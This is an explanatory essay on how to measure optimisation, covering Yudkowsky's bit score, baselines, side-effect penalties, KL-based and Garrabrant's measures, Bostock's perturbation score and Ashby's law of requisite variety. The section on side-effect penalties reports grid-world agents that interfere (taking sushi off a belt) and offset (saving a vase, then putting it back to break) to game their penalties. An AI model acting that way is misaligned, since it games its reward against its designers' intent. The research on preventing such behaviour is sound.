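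Filan considered the cap the weaker counterexample. Yudkowsky's requirement that a goal must shorten the description already excludes it, since "a rigid object of this shape" describes the cap more simply than any goal does. That reply doesn't work for a liver, which is too complicated to describe so simply. If the rest of the body stays as it is, a liver could do hardly anything to raise its owner's bank balance much further, so by this test the liver is close to the best possible optimiser of income.

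One response was that caps and livers are products of optimisers, and that the test really identifies things "downstream" of an optimiser. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of something that optimises the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer hotels without the crust.

Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms, whose goal is to stay on its bottle. If nobody disturbs the bottle, this cap keeps the water in just as an ordinary one does, and removing either has the same result. The caps differ only when someone tries to unscrew them. The removal score and the corrected range are therefore not interchangeable, since an ordinary cap can have a high removal score and a tiny corrected range.

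Later in *The ground of optimization*, Flint responds to the liver case by examining the person together with the whole economy. This system's basin contains the states in which a healthy person with a healthy liver wants to make money, and its target set contains the states in which that person's bank balance is high. The whole is an optimising system because the person can overcome many obstacles. Flint recommends dropping the concept of an optimiser and asking only whether the whole system optimises.

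On this view, removing the liver pushes the system out of its basin. That shows how much the person's income depends on the liver, but not that the liver steers towards a high income. The disadvantage of Flint's answer is that it doesn't score what a single component contributes. This matters less for highly dualistic systems such as the robot and the vase.

Filan wanted a definition based on how a system works internally, so that someone could recognise an optimiser from its code without running it. In a later review of the argument, he said he knew of no such definition.

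### Finding the system before removing it

In *Meaning & Agency*, Demski (2023) objects that an investigator can't remove an agent from a model of the world without first locating it. He discusses Yudkowsky's example of being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any single turn but expects to arrive. A baseline for scoring the friend's driving might have the friend turn at random at every junction.

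Demski points out that this baseline differs from Yudkowsky's actual beliefs. Yudkowsky may think each turn is equally likely to be left or right, but he expects to reach the airport on time whichever way the car turns, because he believes his friend knows the route. To construct the baseline, he must forget his friend's competence but keep his beliefs about the streets, the car and the airport. This may be easy in a particular case, but Demski suspects that a general procedure would need some kind of "agency detector" to identify what to forget. He concludes that the score is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

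Altair proposes a search that could supply the missing step, at least in the Game of Life. The investigator changes small groups of cells, reruns the board and locates the optimiser in the cells whose changes destroy the optimisation. Altair points out that this could wrongly include empty cells, because changing them could create a moving pattern that later hits the optimiser. Filan's liver example raises another problem, since a search for the parts that a person's income depends on would find the liver along with the brain.

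### A fact about the world or about the observer

The discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes a long dispute over whether a baseline describes the world at all. Garrett Baker objected that a score calculated from probabilities seems to fall as the observer learns more. Someone who wrote the robot's code knows that it will tidy the room, so the tidy room doesn't surprise them. They would apparently give the robot a lower optimisation score than a stranger would for the same behaviour.

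Another participant replied that the surprise is that of someone who believes no optimiser is present, not the observer's own, and that the programmer can work this out too. Baker, still unsatisfied, compared the approach to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. The reply was that the score is a measure, not a definition, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

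A third participant felt that length is a property of the object itself, while bits of optimisation are not. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same person pursuing the same taco can get very different scores. Scores can depend on surroundings without being subjective, since tacos really are scarcer in deserts. It is harder to say who decides how scarce they would be "by default".

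MacDermott answered that the robot's 11 bits come from the probability that the room would be tidy without it, not from uncertainty about the robot. Learning more can raise or lower that probability. Anyone who dislikes imaginary worlds can run a controlled experiment, recording what happens to a messy room with the robot, then setting up the same room again and recording what happens without it.

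This answers Baker's objection about the programmer, but the experiment needs many rooms. If the true chance of a room becoming tidy without a robot is 1/2048, then 1,000 rooms without one would more likely than not all stay untidy. About 20,000 rooms would give around ten tidy ones, and the estimated chance would typically be off by about a third. Since the score is a logarithm, that changes it by only about half a bit.

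The experimenter must also decide what counts as "the same room". If every molecule were in the same place each time, every run would presumably end the same way, barring true randomness in physics, and the probability would be 0 or 1. A chance of 1/2048 exists only because something varies between runs, such as draughts, visitors or the position of the toys. Two experimenters who agree on what may vary will get the same answer within sampling error, but the room itself doesn't determine what they should agree on.

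Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* accepts this. In one example, space probes land on a cloudy planet and roll together at the bottom of craters. Their final positions are surprising to someone who expects flat ground but not to someone with a map of the craters. For a rocket that carries samples back to Earth, the baseline could be every position in the surrounding space or only the orbits that its fuel allows. The more an investigator builds into the baseline, the fewer bits of optimisation are left. Altair concludes that the choice depends on what one wants to measure against.

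One participant argued that a measure couldn't do without a baseline, and imagined an ordering that ranks the ordinary laws of physics first, above a vast number of ways in which those laws might break. If we only counted outcomes, anything with that ordering would look like a superb optimiser, because physics continues as usual. Only a baseline that accounts for what would have happened anyway removes this false credit. The participant suspected that any supposedly objective measure would have a baseline hidden inside it.

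A possible exception is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a description of a state. An ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of who observes it. One participant was trying to define optimisation as a reduction in complexity, but the mathematics was unfinished. A robot designed to scatter toys as irregularly as possible is also a problem for this definition, because it may do exactly what its designer intended while making the room more complex.

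*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) takes the observer-based view of a related question, whether something is an agent. It treats features such as memory as part of a modelling strategy that people choose because it predicts well. A baseline can be a choice in the same sense and still give a definite answer once chosen.

### Baselines for penalising side effects

Researchers trying to prevent AI agents from causing needless damage have tested several baselines by experiment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent the following reward at each step:

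reward for the task − β × deviation from the baseline

Here β sets the weight of the penalty. They trained agents in small grid worlds and rated each agent's behaviour from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the best possible behaviour).

The *starting-state baseline* compares the current state of the world with its state when the agent started. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square and can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, the world cannot return to its starting state. Agents with two of the three kinds of penalty took the dish off the belt to prevent this and scored 0, whereas an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *interference*.

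The *inaction baseline* is the world in which the agent has done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere, and agents in the restaurant scored close to 1. The baseline failed in another grid world, where a vase on a belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. Several agents took the vase off, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt to break, a failure called *offsetting*. Because the vase breaks in the inaction baseline, a saved vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Offsetting did not occur with penalties that ignored reversible changes, since taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

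The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change then counts once, when it happens, and the agents no longer put the vase back. In its simplest form, however, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at that step, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues therefore predict what would follow from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing further.

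Even that is not always enough. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) describes a car that accelerates towards a red light with a pedestrian crossing. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when the car accelerates, whether or not it stops later. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving on adds no further penalty and braking may even bring one. The ordinary inaction baseline compares the collision with a world in which the car never set off, so the agent still has a reason to brake.

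Braking is a kind of offsetting, because it cancels the agent's earlier acceleration. Vika therefore suggests returning to the inaction baseline and changing the reward instead. If the agent earns a reward for every moment the vase is safe, not just for lifting it off the belt, it no longer gains by breaking the vase afterwards.

These failures come from incentives, and only measuring a robot gives it no reason to steal sushi. But the same baselines can still mislead an investigator. Comparing the outcome with the starting state would attribute the customer's meal to the robot. Comparing only the final outcome with the result of inaction would show no difference between an agent that saved a vase and then broke it and one that never moved. If a robot starts a dishwasher and then stands still, comparing only its latest action with inaction would not attribute the clean dishes an hour later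 to the robot.

All the inaction baselines also need a definition of doing nothing, and doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Coffee in the car would spill in the crash anyway, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling it. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to specify without tailoring them to the task.

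A commenter asked whether the baseline should describe what ought to happen rather than what would happen by default. Krakovna replied that the baseline is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause, and that specifying what ought to happen usually requires human input for each environment. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) likewise treats the baseline as what happens by default, even when the default is bad. It acknowledges that the right default is often not obvious and leaves the choice to future work.

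## Scoring the difference between two outcome distributions

After choosing a baseline, an investigator measures optimisation by comparing the baseline distribution p with q, the distribution of outcomes that the system achieves. The tidying robot was an easy case because it always tidied the room. Many systems succeed only some of the time, and for these the choice of formula can change which of two systems scores higher.

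A proof in *Optimisation Measures* compares expected utility with Yudkowsky's score using three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, that are equally likely under the baseline. A steady action always produces the outcome with utility 3. A gamble produces the outcome with utility 0 or the one with utility 4, with equal probability. The other scores below follow from the formulas but do not appear in the post.

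### Expected utility and average bits

The simplest comparison is the gain in expected utility:

gain = Σ q(x)u(x) − Σ p(x)u(x)

Here u(x) is the utility of outcome x, and Σ means the sum over all outcomes. The baseline has an expected utility of 7/3, or about 2.33. The steady action has 3, a gain of 0.67, and the gamble has 2, a loss of 0.33. Anyone who accepts these utilities should prefer leaving things alone to taking the gamble.

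Yudkowsky's formula scores a single outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends it to an action by averaging over the outcomes that the action might produce:

average score = Σ q(x) × [−log₂ p(outcomes at least as good as x)]

The outcome worth 0 scores 0 bits, because every outcome is at least as good. The outcome worth 3 scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.585, and the outcome worth 4 scores −log₂(1/3), or 1.585. The steady action therefore scores 0.585 bits, while the gamble scores higher, at half of 1.585, or 0.792, though it is the worse action.

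This happens because bits measure an outcome's rarity, not its value. Moving from 3 to 4 adds a whole bit, while moving from 0 to 3 adds only 0.585 bits, although the gain in value is three times as large.

The average score is also above zero for leaving things alone. It is (0 + 0.585 + 1.585)/3, or 0.723 bits, which is more than the steady action's score. With very many finely graded outcomes, the baseline's average approaches 1.44 bits. An average score means little unless the investigator reports the baseline's average next to it.

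For cases where the utilities are known, Yudkowsky suggests a different approach in *Measuring Optimization Power*, which is to ask how improbably high a plan's expected utility is compared with all the possible plans. Suppose there are three equally likely plans: the steady action, the gamble and leaving things alone. The steady action has the highest expected utility and scores 1.585 bits, while the gamble has the lowest and scores 0. This ranks the two actions correctly, but it requires a probability distribution over plans as well as one over outcomes.

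### KL divergence

Plain KL divergence ignores utilities altogether:

KL divergence of q from p = Σ q(x) log₂(q(x)/p(x))

For the steady action, only one term is left, 1 × log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The gamble has two terms of ½ × log₂(3/2) each, which add up to 0.585 bits. The steady action scores higher because it narrows three possibilities to one, while the gamble leaves two. An action that always produced the outcome worth 0 would also score 1.585 bits.

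### Garrabrant's measure

The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested a way to give KL divergence a goal. The measure is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good as the system's. Let r be any distribution over the outcomes. If the system's expected utility is at least as high as the baseline's, then

score = the smallest value of Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/r(x)), over every r with at least the expected utility of q

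For the steady action, write r as (x, y, z), the probabilities of the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. They add up to 1, and 3y + 4z must equal 3, since aiming higher would only take more disturbance. These two conditions give x = z/3 and y = 1 − 4z/3. Because the baseline is the same for all three outcomes, the divergence is smallest where the product xyz is largest. That product is z²(1 − 4z/3)/3, which peaks at z = 1/2, so the closest distribution is (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). The score is

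⅓ × [log₂ 2 + log₂ 1 + log₂(2/3)] = ⅓ × (1 + 0 − 0.585) = 0.138 bits

Compared with the baseline, this distribution moves a sixth of the probability from the worst outcome to the best and leaves the middle outcome's probability unchanged. The steady action changes the probabilities far more, and *Optimisation Measures* calls such excess change wasted motion.

For results that get worse, *Optimisation Measures* adds a counterpart, which is the smallest disturbance that would bring things back to a level as good as the baseline:

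score = −(the smallest value of Σ q(x) log₂(q(x)/r(x)), over every r with at least the expected utility of p)

The gamble is (1/2, 0, 1/2), and r now needs an expected utility of 7/3. The closest distribution stays on the gamble's two outcomes and shifts some weight to the better one, until 4z = 7/3. That gives (5/12, 0, 7/12), and the score is

−½ × [log₂(6/5) + log₂(6/7)] = −½ × (0.263 − 0.222) = −0.020 bits

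| Measure | Steady action | Gamble | Leaving things alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in expected utility | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Average Yudkowsky score (bits) | 0.585 | 0.792 | 0.723 |
| KL divergence from the baseline (bits) | 1.585 | 0.585 | 0 |
| Garrabrant's measure (bits) | 0.138 | −0.020 | 0 |

Garrabrant's formula for gains puts the baseline first in the KL divergence. A perfect system, which always produced the outcome worth 4, would therefore score infinity, because the baseline includes outcomes that the system never produces. A system that always produced the outcome worth 0 would score only −1.26. If r came first instead, the steady action would score 0.123 bits and the perfect system 1.585. *Optimisation Measures* acknowledges that KL divergence is only one possible notion of disturbance.

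### What a good measure should satisfy

*Optimisation Measures* lists seven requirements, or desiderata, for a measure based on utilities:

- Continuity: a tiny change in p, q or the utilities never makes the score jump.
- Invariance under scaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Invariance under translation: so does adding the same number to every utility.
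- Zero for unchanged expected utility: a system that leaves expected utility where it was scores 0.
- Strict monotonicity: of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility scores higher.
- Convex-linearity: if a coin decides between two actions, the score is the average of their two scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- "Interesting and not weird": the measure gives insights that would be hard to get from utilities directly, and it has no bizarre sensitivities.

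The two invariance requirements follow from the arbitrary zero point and unit of utility. Convex-linearity comes from an analogy with information theory, where each message carries a certain amount of information and the entropy of a source is the average amount over its messages. Convex-linearity similarly lets each outcome have its own score.

Yudkowsky's average score satisfies both invariance requirements and convex-linearity. It fails strict monotonicity and zero for unchanged expected utility, as the example shows. It also fails continuity. If the utility of the middle outcome rises from 3 to 3.999, the best outcome still scores 1.585 bits, but at 4 the two outcomes tie and the score drops to 0.585 bits.

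The "not weird" requirement came from an earlier attempt to include utilities by counting each outcome's advantage over the worst one. In the example, these advantages are 0, 3 and 4, and the formula gives the steady action 0 bits and the gamble 0.404. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises the scores to 0.583 and 0.791, closer to Yudkowsky's. *Optimisation Measures* claims that such an outcome can instead make the score arbitrarily low. The arithmetic doesn't support that claim, but the complaint still holds because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score at all.

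### Why the first six requirements leave only expected utility

According to the main result in *Optimisation Measures*, a measure satisfies the first six requirements only if it has the form

score = k × (expected utility under q − expected utility under p)

where k is a positive number. It can depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on the action.

The three-outcome example shows why. By convex-linearity, each outcome has its own score, which we can call s₀, s₃ and s₄, and the score of an action is the average over its outcomes. Getting 3 for certain has the same expected utility as a lottery with a 1/4 chance of 0 and a 3/4 chance of 4. The two must therefore score the same, because any slightly better lottery has to score more than the certain 3 and any slightly worse one less:

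s₃ = ¼s₀ + ¾s₄

The baseline must score zero, so s₀ + s₃ + s₄ = 0. Up to a choice of unit, the two equations fix the scores in the proportions −7 : 2 : 5, which are also the proportions of the utilities after subtracting the baseline average of 7/3. The steady action therefore scores 2 units and the gamble scores (−7 + 5)/2 = −1. Any measure that satisfies the six requirements must give these two scores in the ratio 2 : −1.

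The general proof follows the same route. Strict monotonicity means that the outcome scores rank all lotteries in the same order as the utilities do. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two utility functions that rank all lotteries in the same order can differ only in their zero point and unit. The baseline fixes the zero point, so only the unit, k, is left to choose.

The six requirements contradict each other unless we exclude an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. If we shrink every utility towards zero, the score must stay the same under the scaling requirement, but under continuity it must approach the indifferent agent's score, which is zero.

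A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed two ways to set the unit. The first divides the gain by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which is 1.70 here, so the steady action scores 0.39 and the gamble scores −0.20. The second divides the gain by the largest gain possible, 4 − 2.33, so a perfect result scores 1, the steady action 0.4 and the gamble −0.2. The commenter thought the first suited weak optimisers and the second suited strong ones, which come close to the maximum.

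Expressing utilities in bits doesn't avoid the result either. The researcher John Wentworth showed how to convert a utility function into a probability distribution, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* works through a version in which each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. In the example, the probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25. A code designed for them needs an average of 1.64 bits to describe the outcome of the steady action and 2.64 bits for the gamble. The difference of 1 bit equals the difference in expected utility. Doubling all the utilities makes it 2 bits, so the scale of this measure is as arbitrary as the scale of the utilities.

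*Optimisation Measures* treats the result as moderately strong evidence that no measure can satisfy all seven requirements, but not as proof, since some subtle choice of k might still be interesting.

### What Garrabrant's measure gives up

Garrabrant's measure is not convex-linear, meaning that the score of a mixture can differ from the average score of its parts. Suppose a coin flip determines whether the system takes the steady action or the gamble. The two actions' scores average 0.059 bits, but the combined distribution has an expected utility of 2.5, which takes only 0.007 bits of disturbance to reach. Small improvements on the baseline require very few bits, and each further improvement requires more. Without convex-linearity, the measure can score distributions but has no scores for single outcomes from which to calculate those of distributions. *Optimisation Measures* compares this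 to having entropy without information.

The post also states that the measure satisfies the other five formal requirements. That seems right for gains, again excluding the indifferent agent, but strict monotonicity fails for losses. Consider an action with a 33% chance of the outcome worth 0 and a 67% chance of the one worth 3. Its expected utility is 2.01, slightly higher than the gamble's 2, yet it scores lower, at −0.044 bits compared with the gamble's −0.020. The published proof covers only gains in detail, with a remark that losses are similar.

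A footnote to *Optimisation Measures* offers an alternative that scores deliberate harm by the smallest disturbance that would do at least as badly. This score depends only on the action's expected utility, so it ranks actions in the right order. The gamble would score −0.026 bits. Investigators comparing harmful results should use this version or the plain loss in expected utility.

Neither post covers tasks done one after another, which *Optimisation Measures* considers the most interesting direction for further work. Shannon required the information in two independent events to equal the sum of the information in each, and a similar rule for optimisation seems natural. KL divergence follows this rule, but Garrabrant's measure, as published, does not quite. If the steady action succeeds in two independent copies of the example and the goal is total utility, the score is 0.260 bits, slightly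 less than twice the 0.138 bits for one copy.

### Difficult but useless feats

A commenter under *Optimisation Measures* questioned two of the requirements, strict monotonicity and zero for unchanged expected utility. Suppose someone wants to maximise their income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. It is strange to conclude that the robbery takes less optimisation because it pays less than the job, when it seems much harder to pull off.

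The reply in the discussion accepted that difficulty is reasonable to measure, but defended giving credit only for useful optimisation. A robbery is less impressive if the robber neither enjoys it nor makes much money from it, however difficult it was. The reply added that a good result can be a rough sign of how many options someone had, but a difficult one can't, because people don't usually aim for difficulty.

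Both sides have a point, but they want different things measured. Switching to Yudkowsky's score would not satisfy the commenter, because the robbery also ranks lower when we order outcomes by income. KL divergence would give the robbery a high score if it was very unlikely under the baseline, but it would also give a high score to an equally unlikely accident. None of the four formulas measures how hard a result was for the system that achieved it.

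### Altair's case for orderings

Altair disputes using utilities at all, but in 2012 proposed a measure that divides the rate of change of expected utility by the absolute value of expected utility. *Optimisation Measures* adapts this to two distributions by dividing the gain by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility. The steady action then scores 0.67/2.33, or 0.29. But if we add 10 to every utility, which doesn't change anyone's preferences, the score falls to 0.05.

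Altair later distinguished optimisation, which is movement up an ordering, from agents, which need utilities to choose between gambles. Gradient descent, the downhill method in the square-root program, follows the slope without weighing gambles. Natural selection doesn't weigh them either, since mutations occur at random and some of the organisms that carry them die. In the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair reports never having needed to put weights on an ordering when trying to understand optimisation. Dovetail's *Optimization* similarly lists expected utility only among the measures that require the system to contain an identifiable optimiser.

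One participant wondered whether weights might make sense even without an agent. If a ball gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies could serve as something like utilities. The participant admitted it would be circular to derive utilities from a system's behaviour and then use them to score the same behaviour.

Altair also works only with deterministic systems, which follow a single course from each starting state, so there are no chances to average over. The case for orderings is strong in that setting. The steady action's outcome scores 0.585 bits, and the gamble is treated as two separate courses of events, scoring 0 and 1.585 bits. Averaging the bits treats 0, 0.585 and 1.585 as if they were the utilities of the three outcomes, which introduces a utility function that nobody chose. Investigators who trust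 only the ordering can avoid this by reporting how often each score occurred.

### Choosing a formula

Gain in expected utility is the best choice for deciding which of several actions serves a known goal, provided that the utilities are credible. It is also the easiest to estimate, because an experimenter needs only the average utility of runs with and without the system. The other three formulas depend on the probabilities of individual outcomes, and measuring the probabilities of rare outcomes takes many runs.

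Yudkowsky's score suits a single observed outcome when the investigator knows how the outcomes rank but not their utilities. KL divergence measures how much a system changes the outcome distribution, whatever the system's goal, and a later section uses it to follow effects over distance. Garrabrant's measure suits gains when the utilities are known but their unit is arbitrary. It ranks improvements over a given baseline exactly as expected utility does, so its only advantage is that it gives a score in bits.

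Even that scale doesn't make systems with different goals comparable. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two identical agents, one with an easy task and the other with an almost impossible one. It is unclear whether a measure should rate them equally, because only their goals differ, or favour the one that succeeds. The commenter advised using utilities only to compare agents with the same utility function. The reply was that the agent with the easy task would probably score higher, which may be unfair, but that a score unaffected by the choice of unit is still useful for a single goal.

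## Measuring how much of a perturbation the system's response cancels

As long as nothing unexpected happens, a robot that repeats the same movements every day can score as well on all four formulas as one that watches the room and adapts. To tell them apart, an experimenter can disturb the world and compare what happens when the robot is free to respond with what happens when its actions are held fixed. In the barrier trials, if the experimenter makes the robot repeat the movements it made on a clear slope, it will lose the successes that depended on reacting to the barrier.

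J Bostock developed a measure of this kind in a series of posts on LessWrong in July 2022. He wanted to avoid "null actions" (standard ways of doing nothing) and comparisons with a world in which the optimiser doesn't exist, because different null actions give different answers. The tidying robot had this problem, with scores ranging from 1 to 11 bits for the same tidy room. Bostock also wanted a definition that covers a system that acts only once, works in a world without chance, and needs no universal clock.

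### Breaking the link between thermostat and room

Bostock's first version divides the world into a room, which is hot, warm or cold, and a thermostat, which is on high, low or off. At each step, high heats the room by one level, low doesn't change it, and off lets it cool by one level. The temperature can't go above hot or below cold. At the same time, the thermostat switches to off if the room was hot at the start of the step, low if it was warm and high if it was cold. The table gives the next state for each of the nine combinations.

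| Room now | Thermostat switches to | Next temperature if the thermostat was off | If it was on low | If it was on high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | off | warm | hot | hot |
| Warm | low | cold | warm | hot |
| Cold | high | cold | cold | warm |

Suppose the system is equally likely to start with the room cold and the thermostat on high, the room warm and the thermostat on low, or the room hot and the thermostat off. After one step the room is warm in all three cases, and the thermostat may be on any setting. *Entropy* measures the remaining uncertainty as the average number of bits needed to specify the state. For three equally likely states it is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

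Bostock then breaks the correlation between temperature and setting. Each temperature and each setting is as common as before, but the two are now independent, so all nine combinations are equally likely. One step later, five combinations have probability 1/9 and two have probability 2/9, which gives an entropy of 2.7 bits. The difference, 1.1 bits, is the strength of the optimisation.

A smarter thermostat also responds to its own current setting. If the room is cold and the heating is on high, or the room is hot and the heating is off, the room is about to become warm, so the thermostat switches to low straight away. From the same three starting states, this system always ends with the room warm and the heating on low, so the entropy is zero. Breaking the correlation raises the entropy to 2.2 bits, so the strength is 2.2 bits.

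If we follow the table for more steps, the smarter thermostat does better. It settles at warm from all nine starting states within three steps, whereas the ordinary one ends up cycling endlessly between hot and cold from eight of them. But after one step, the room is certain to be warm with either thermostat, so the whole difference between 1.1 and 2.2 bits comes from uncertainty about the thermostat's own setting. Scoring only the room would give 1.6 bits for both.

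The scores also depend on the starting probabilities. When Bostock started with all nine combinations equally likely and let the system run for one step before breaking the correlation, the ordinary thermostat scored zero and the smarter one scored 1.1 bits. When he moved on to continuous temperatures, entropy was also a problem because it depends on the choice of coordinates and can be negative. He eventually dropped probability distributions and measured the effect of a single small change.

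### Three runs of the same world

The later version compares three runs:

- w, in which nobody disturbs the room;
- x, in which the experimenter slightly changes the room's temperature and the thermostat reacts;
- y, in which the experimenter makes the same change but the thermostat repeats what it did in w.

The score compares the gap that survives with the response active and the gap that survives with it frozen:

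score = −ln |(x − w)/(y − w)|

Here x, w and y stand for the room's temperature at a chosen later time. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, the score is in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A score of one nat means the response shrank the gap by a factor of e, about 2.72, compared with the frozen run. A score of zero means the response made no difference to the gap, and a negative score means it made the gap larger.

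The frozen run is still a counterfactual, but the undisturbed run determines everything the thermostat does in it, so nobody has to decide what counts as doing nothing. The investigator still chooses the boundary, which quantity to disturb, which quantity to observe and when to observe it.

Bostock's continuous thermostat follows two rules. Its setting T is the room's previous temperature R minus the desired temperature d, and the room then changes in proportion to that setting:

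T(t) = R(t−1) − d

R(t) = R(t−1) − k·T(t−1)

The constant k is the strength of the heating and cooling. Substituting the first rule into the second gives R(t) = R(t−1) − k[R(t−2) − d]. Runs w and x both follow this rule, so when we subtract one from the other, d cancels and the gap e between them obeys

e(t) = e(t−1) − k·e(t−2)

In run y the thermostat's settings are the same as in w, so the original gap never changes. If that gap is 1 and k is 0.01, the gap with the response active is 1, 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.9701 over the first few steps. It soon shrinks by almost the same factor at each step. That factor, λ, must satisfy λ² = λ − k, and the larger solution is

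λ = [1 + √(1 − 4k)]/2

For k = 0.01, λ is 0.9899. After 1,000 steps, about 1/25,000 of the gap remains, and the score is 10.1 nats. For k = 0.02, about 1/890,000,000 remains, and the score is 20.6 nats. This matches Bostock's report that doubling k doubled the score. He also found that the score didn't depend on the size of the initial change, or on a large, regular temperature swing he added to all three runs. Both results follow from the subtraction, which cancels anything the runs share.

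Doubling k helps only while k is small, because the thermostat acts on an old reading. At k = 0.25 the score after 1,000 steps is 686 nats, but at k = 0.5 it drops to 347 because the thermostat overcorrects and the gap swings between positive and negative. At k = 0.5 the gap is exactly zero after three steps, so the score at that step is infinite. Above k = 1 the swings grow, and the thermostat makes the disturbance worse.

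A simulation can produce the three runs exactly by reusing the same random numbers. In a real room, the weather differs between runs and distorts both gaps, so an experimenter needs either a disturbance much larger than the weather's effect or many repeated runs.

Real sensors also limit how small the disturbance can be. Bostock defines the score as the limit as the change shrinks to zero, but a thermometer that shows whole degrees will almost never register a change of 0.001 degrees. The thermostat would then behave identically in x and y and score zero, however well it corrects a change of five degrees. For such equipment, it makes more sense to use a disturbance of the size that matters and report that size with the score.

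### A heater with limited power

The continuous thermostat can heat and cool without limit, so Bostock also tried one with a maximum power. Within one degree of its 25-degree target, this thermostat responds in proportion to the error. Further away, it heats or cools the room at a constant one degree per unit of time.

If the room starts at 10 degrees, the heater runs at full power whether or not someone has just warmed the room by a tenth of a degree. The gap stays the same in both disturbed runs, so the score after ten units of time is zero, even though the heater has raised the temperature by ten degrees. Removing the heater would reveal that contribution, but freezing its response can't, because the heater runs at full power either way.

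Bostock calculated the fraction of the gap that the heater cancelled, 1 − (x − w)/(y − w), for starting temperatures between 5 and 45 degrees, and added up the results. After ten units of time the total was 19.96, and halving the heater's power reduced it to 9.98. The first total is close to 20 because a heater that changes the temperature by one degree per unit of time can bring a room that starts up to ten degrees above or below the target almost all the way to it. In this case, adding up the effects of tiny disturbances gives roughly the width of the temperature range that the heater can correct.

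### The Lorenz system

Bostock's hardest tests used the Lorenz system, three equations that began as a simplified model of moving air. They describe how three quantities, a, b and c, change together. A constant, ρ, determines whether the quantities settle down or behave chaotically.

With ρ = 0.8, all three quantities approach zero from any start. Bostock treated a as the possible optimiser, disturbed b and found a negative score. The score is negative because, close to zero, b changes at the rate 0.8a − b and a quickly follows b, so raising b also raises a, which slows b's return to zero. Using the standard equations with Bostock's constants, about 15% of a small disturbance to b remains after ten units of time if a can react, compared with 0.005% if a is frozen, which gives a score of about −8 nats.

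Bostock considered this result important because it shows that a whole system can settle without its parts correcting one another. An investigator who saw only that *b* returned to zero might have wrongly concluded that *a* brought it back.

When he disturbed c instead, the two gaps briefly had opposite signs, so their ratio was negative and had no real logarithm. Taking the absolute value, as in the formula above, gives a real score unless one of the gaps is zero, but it hides the change of sign. A response that turns a gap of +2 into −1 gets the same score as one that reduces it to +1.

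With ρ = 28 the system is chaotic, so tiny differences grow until the runs no longer resemble each other. The scores fluctuated wildly and tended to become negative. Making the initial disturbance ten or a hundred times smaller left the results mostly unchanged, which suggests that the score is well defined even when the system is chaotic. The score is still hard to use because it can depend heavily on exactly when it is measured. Bostock hoped to apply the method to neural networks next.

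### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Bostock's continuous thermostat can cancel almost all of a disturbance because it reads the temperature with perfect precision and has infinitely many settings. Real controllers have limited precision and finitely many settings. In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of self-regulating systems), called the resulting limit the *law of requisite variety*, which the Cybernetics Society quotes as "only variety can destroy variety".

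Suppose nine kinds of weather would leave a room at nine different temperatures if the thermostat stayed on any one of its three settings. At best, the thermostat can divide the nine kinds of weather into three groups and use a different setting for each. Every group still contains three kinds of weather that lead to different temperatures, so at least three temperatures remain possible. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) writes the law as

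V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R)

where V(E) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's responses and V(E′) that of the outcomes. If we measure variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the example gives 3.17 − 1.58 = 1.58 bits, or three temperatures.

Having enough settings does not guarantee that a system will cancel a perturbation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do, and applies the law to what it will do. A heater with a hundred settings and a broken thermometer cannot match its setting to the weather. A heater also needs enough power, or no setting will keep the room warm in a blizzard.

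Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that variety can also fall by itself. A bacterium can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet this is usually enough to find food and escape poisons in a complex environment. Thick walls likewise passively reduce the variety of temperatures in a room. A more general limit on correction has to count such passive effects separately.

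### Bits observed and bits removed

Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, had already connected his law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much noise a correction channel can remove. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that allows for passive effects:

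entropy removed ≤ most entropy removable without observing + information observed

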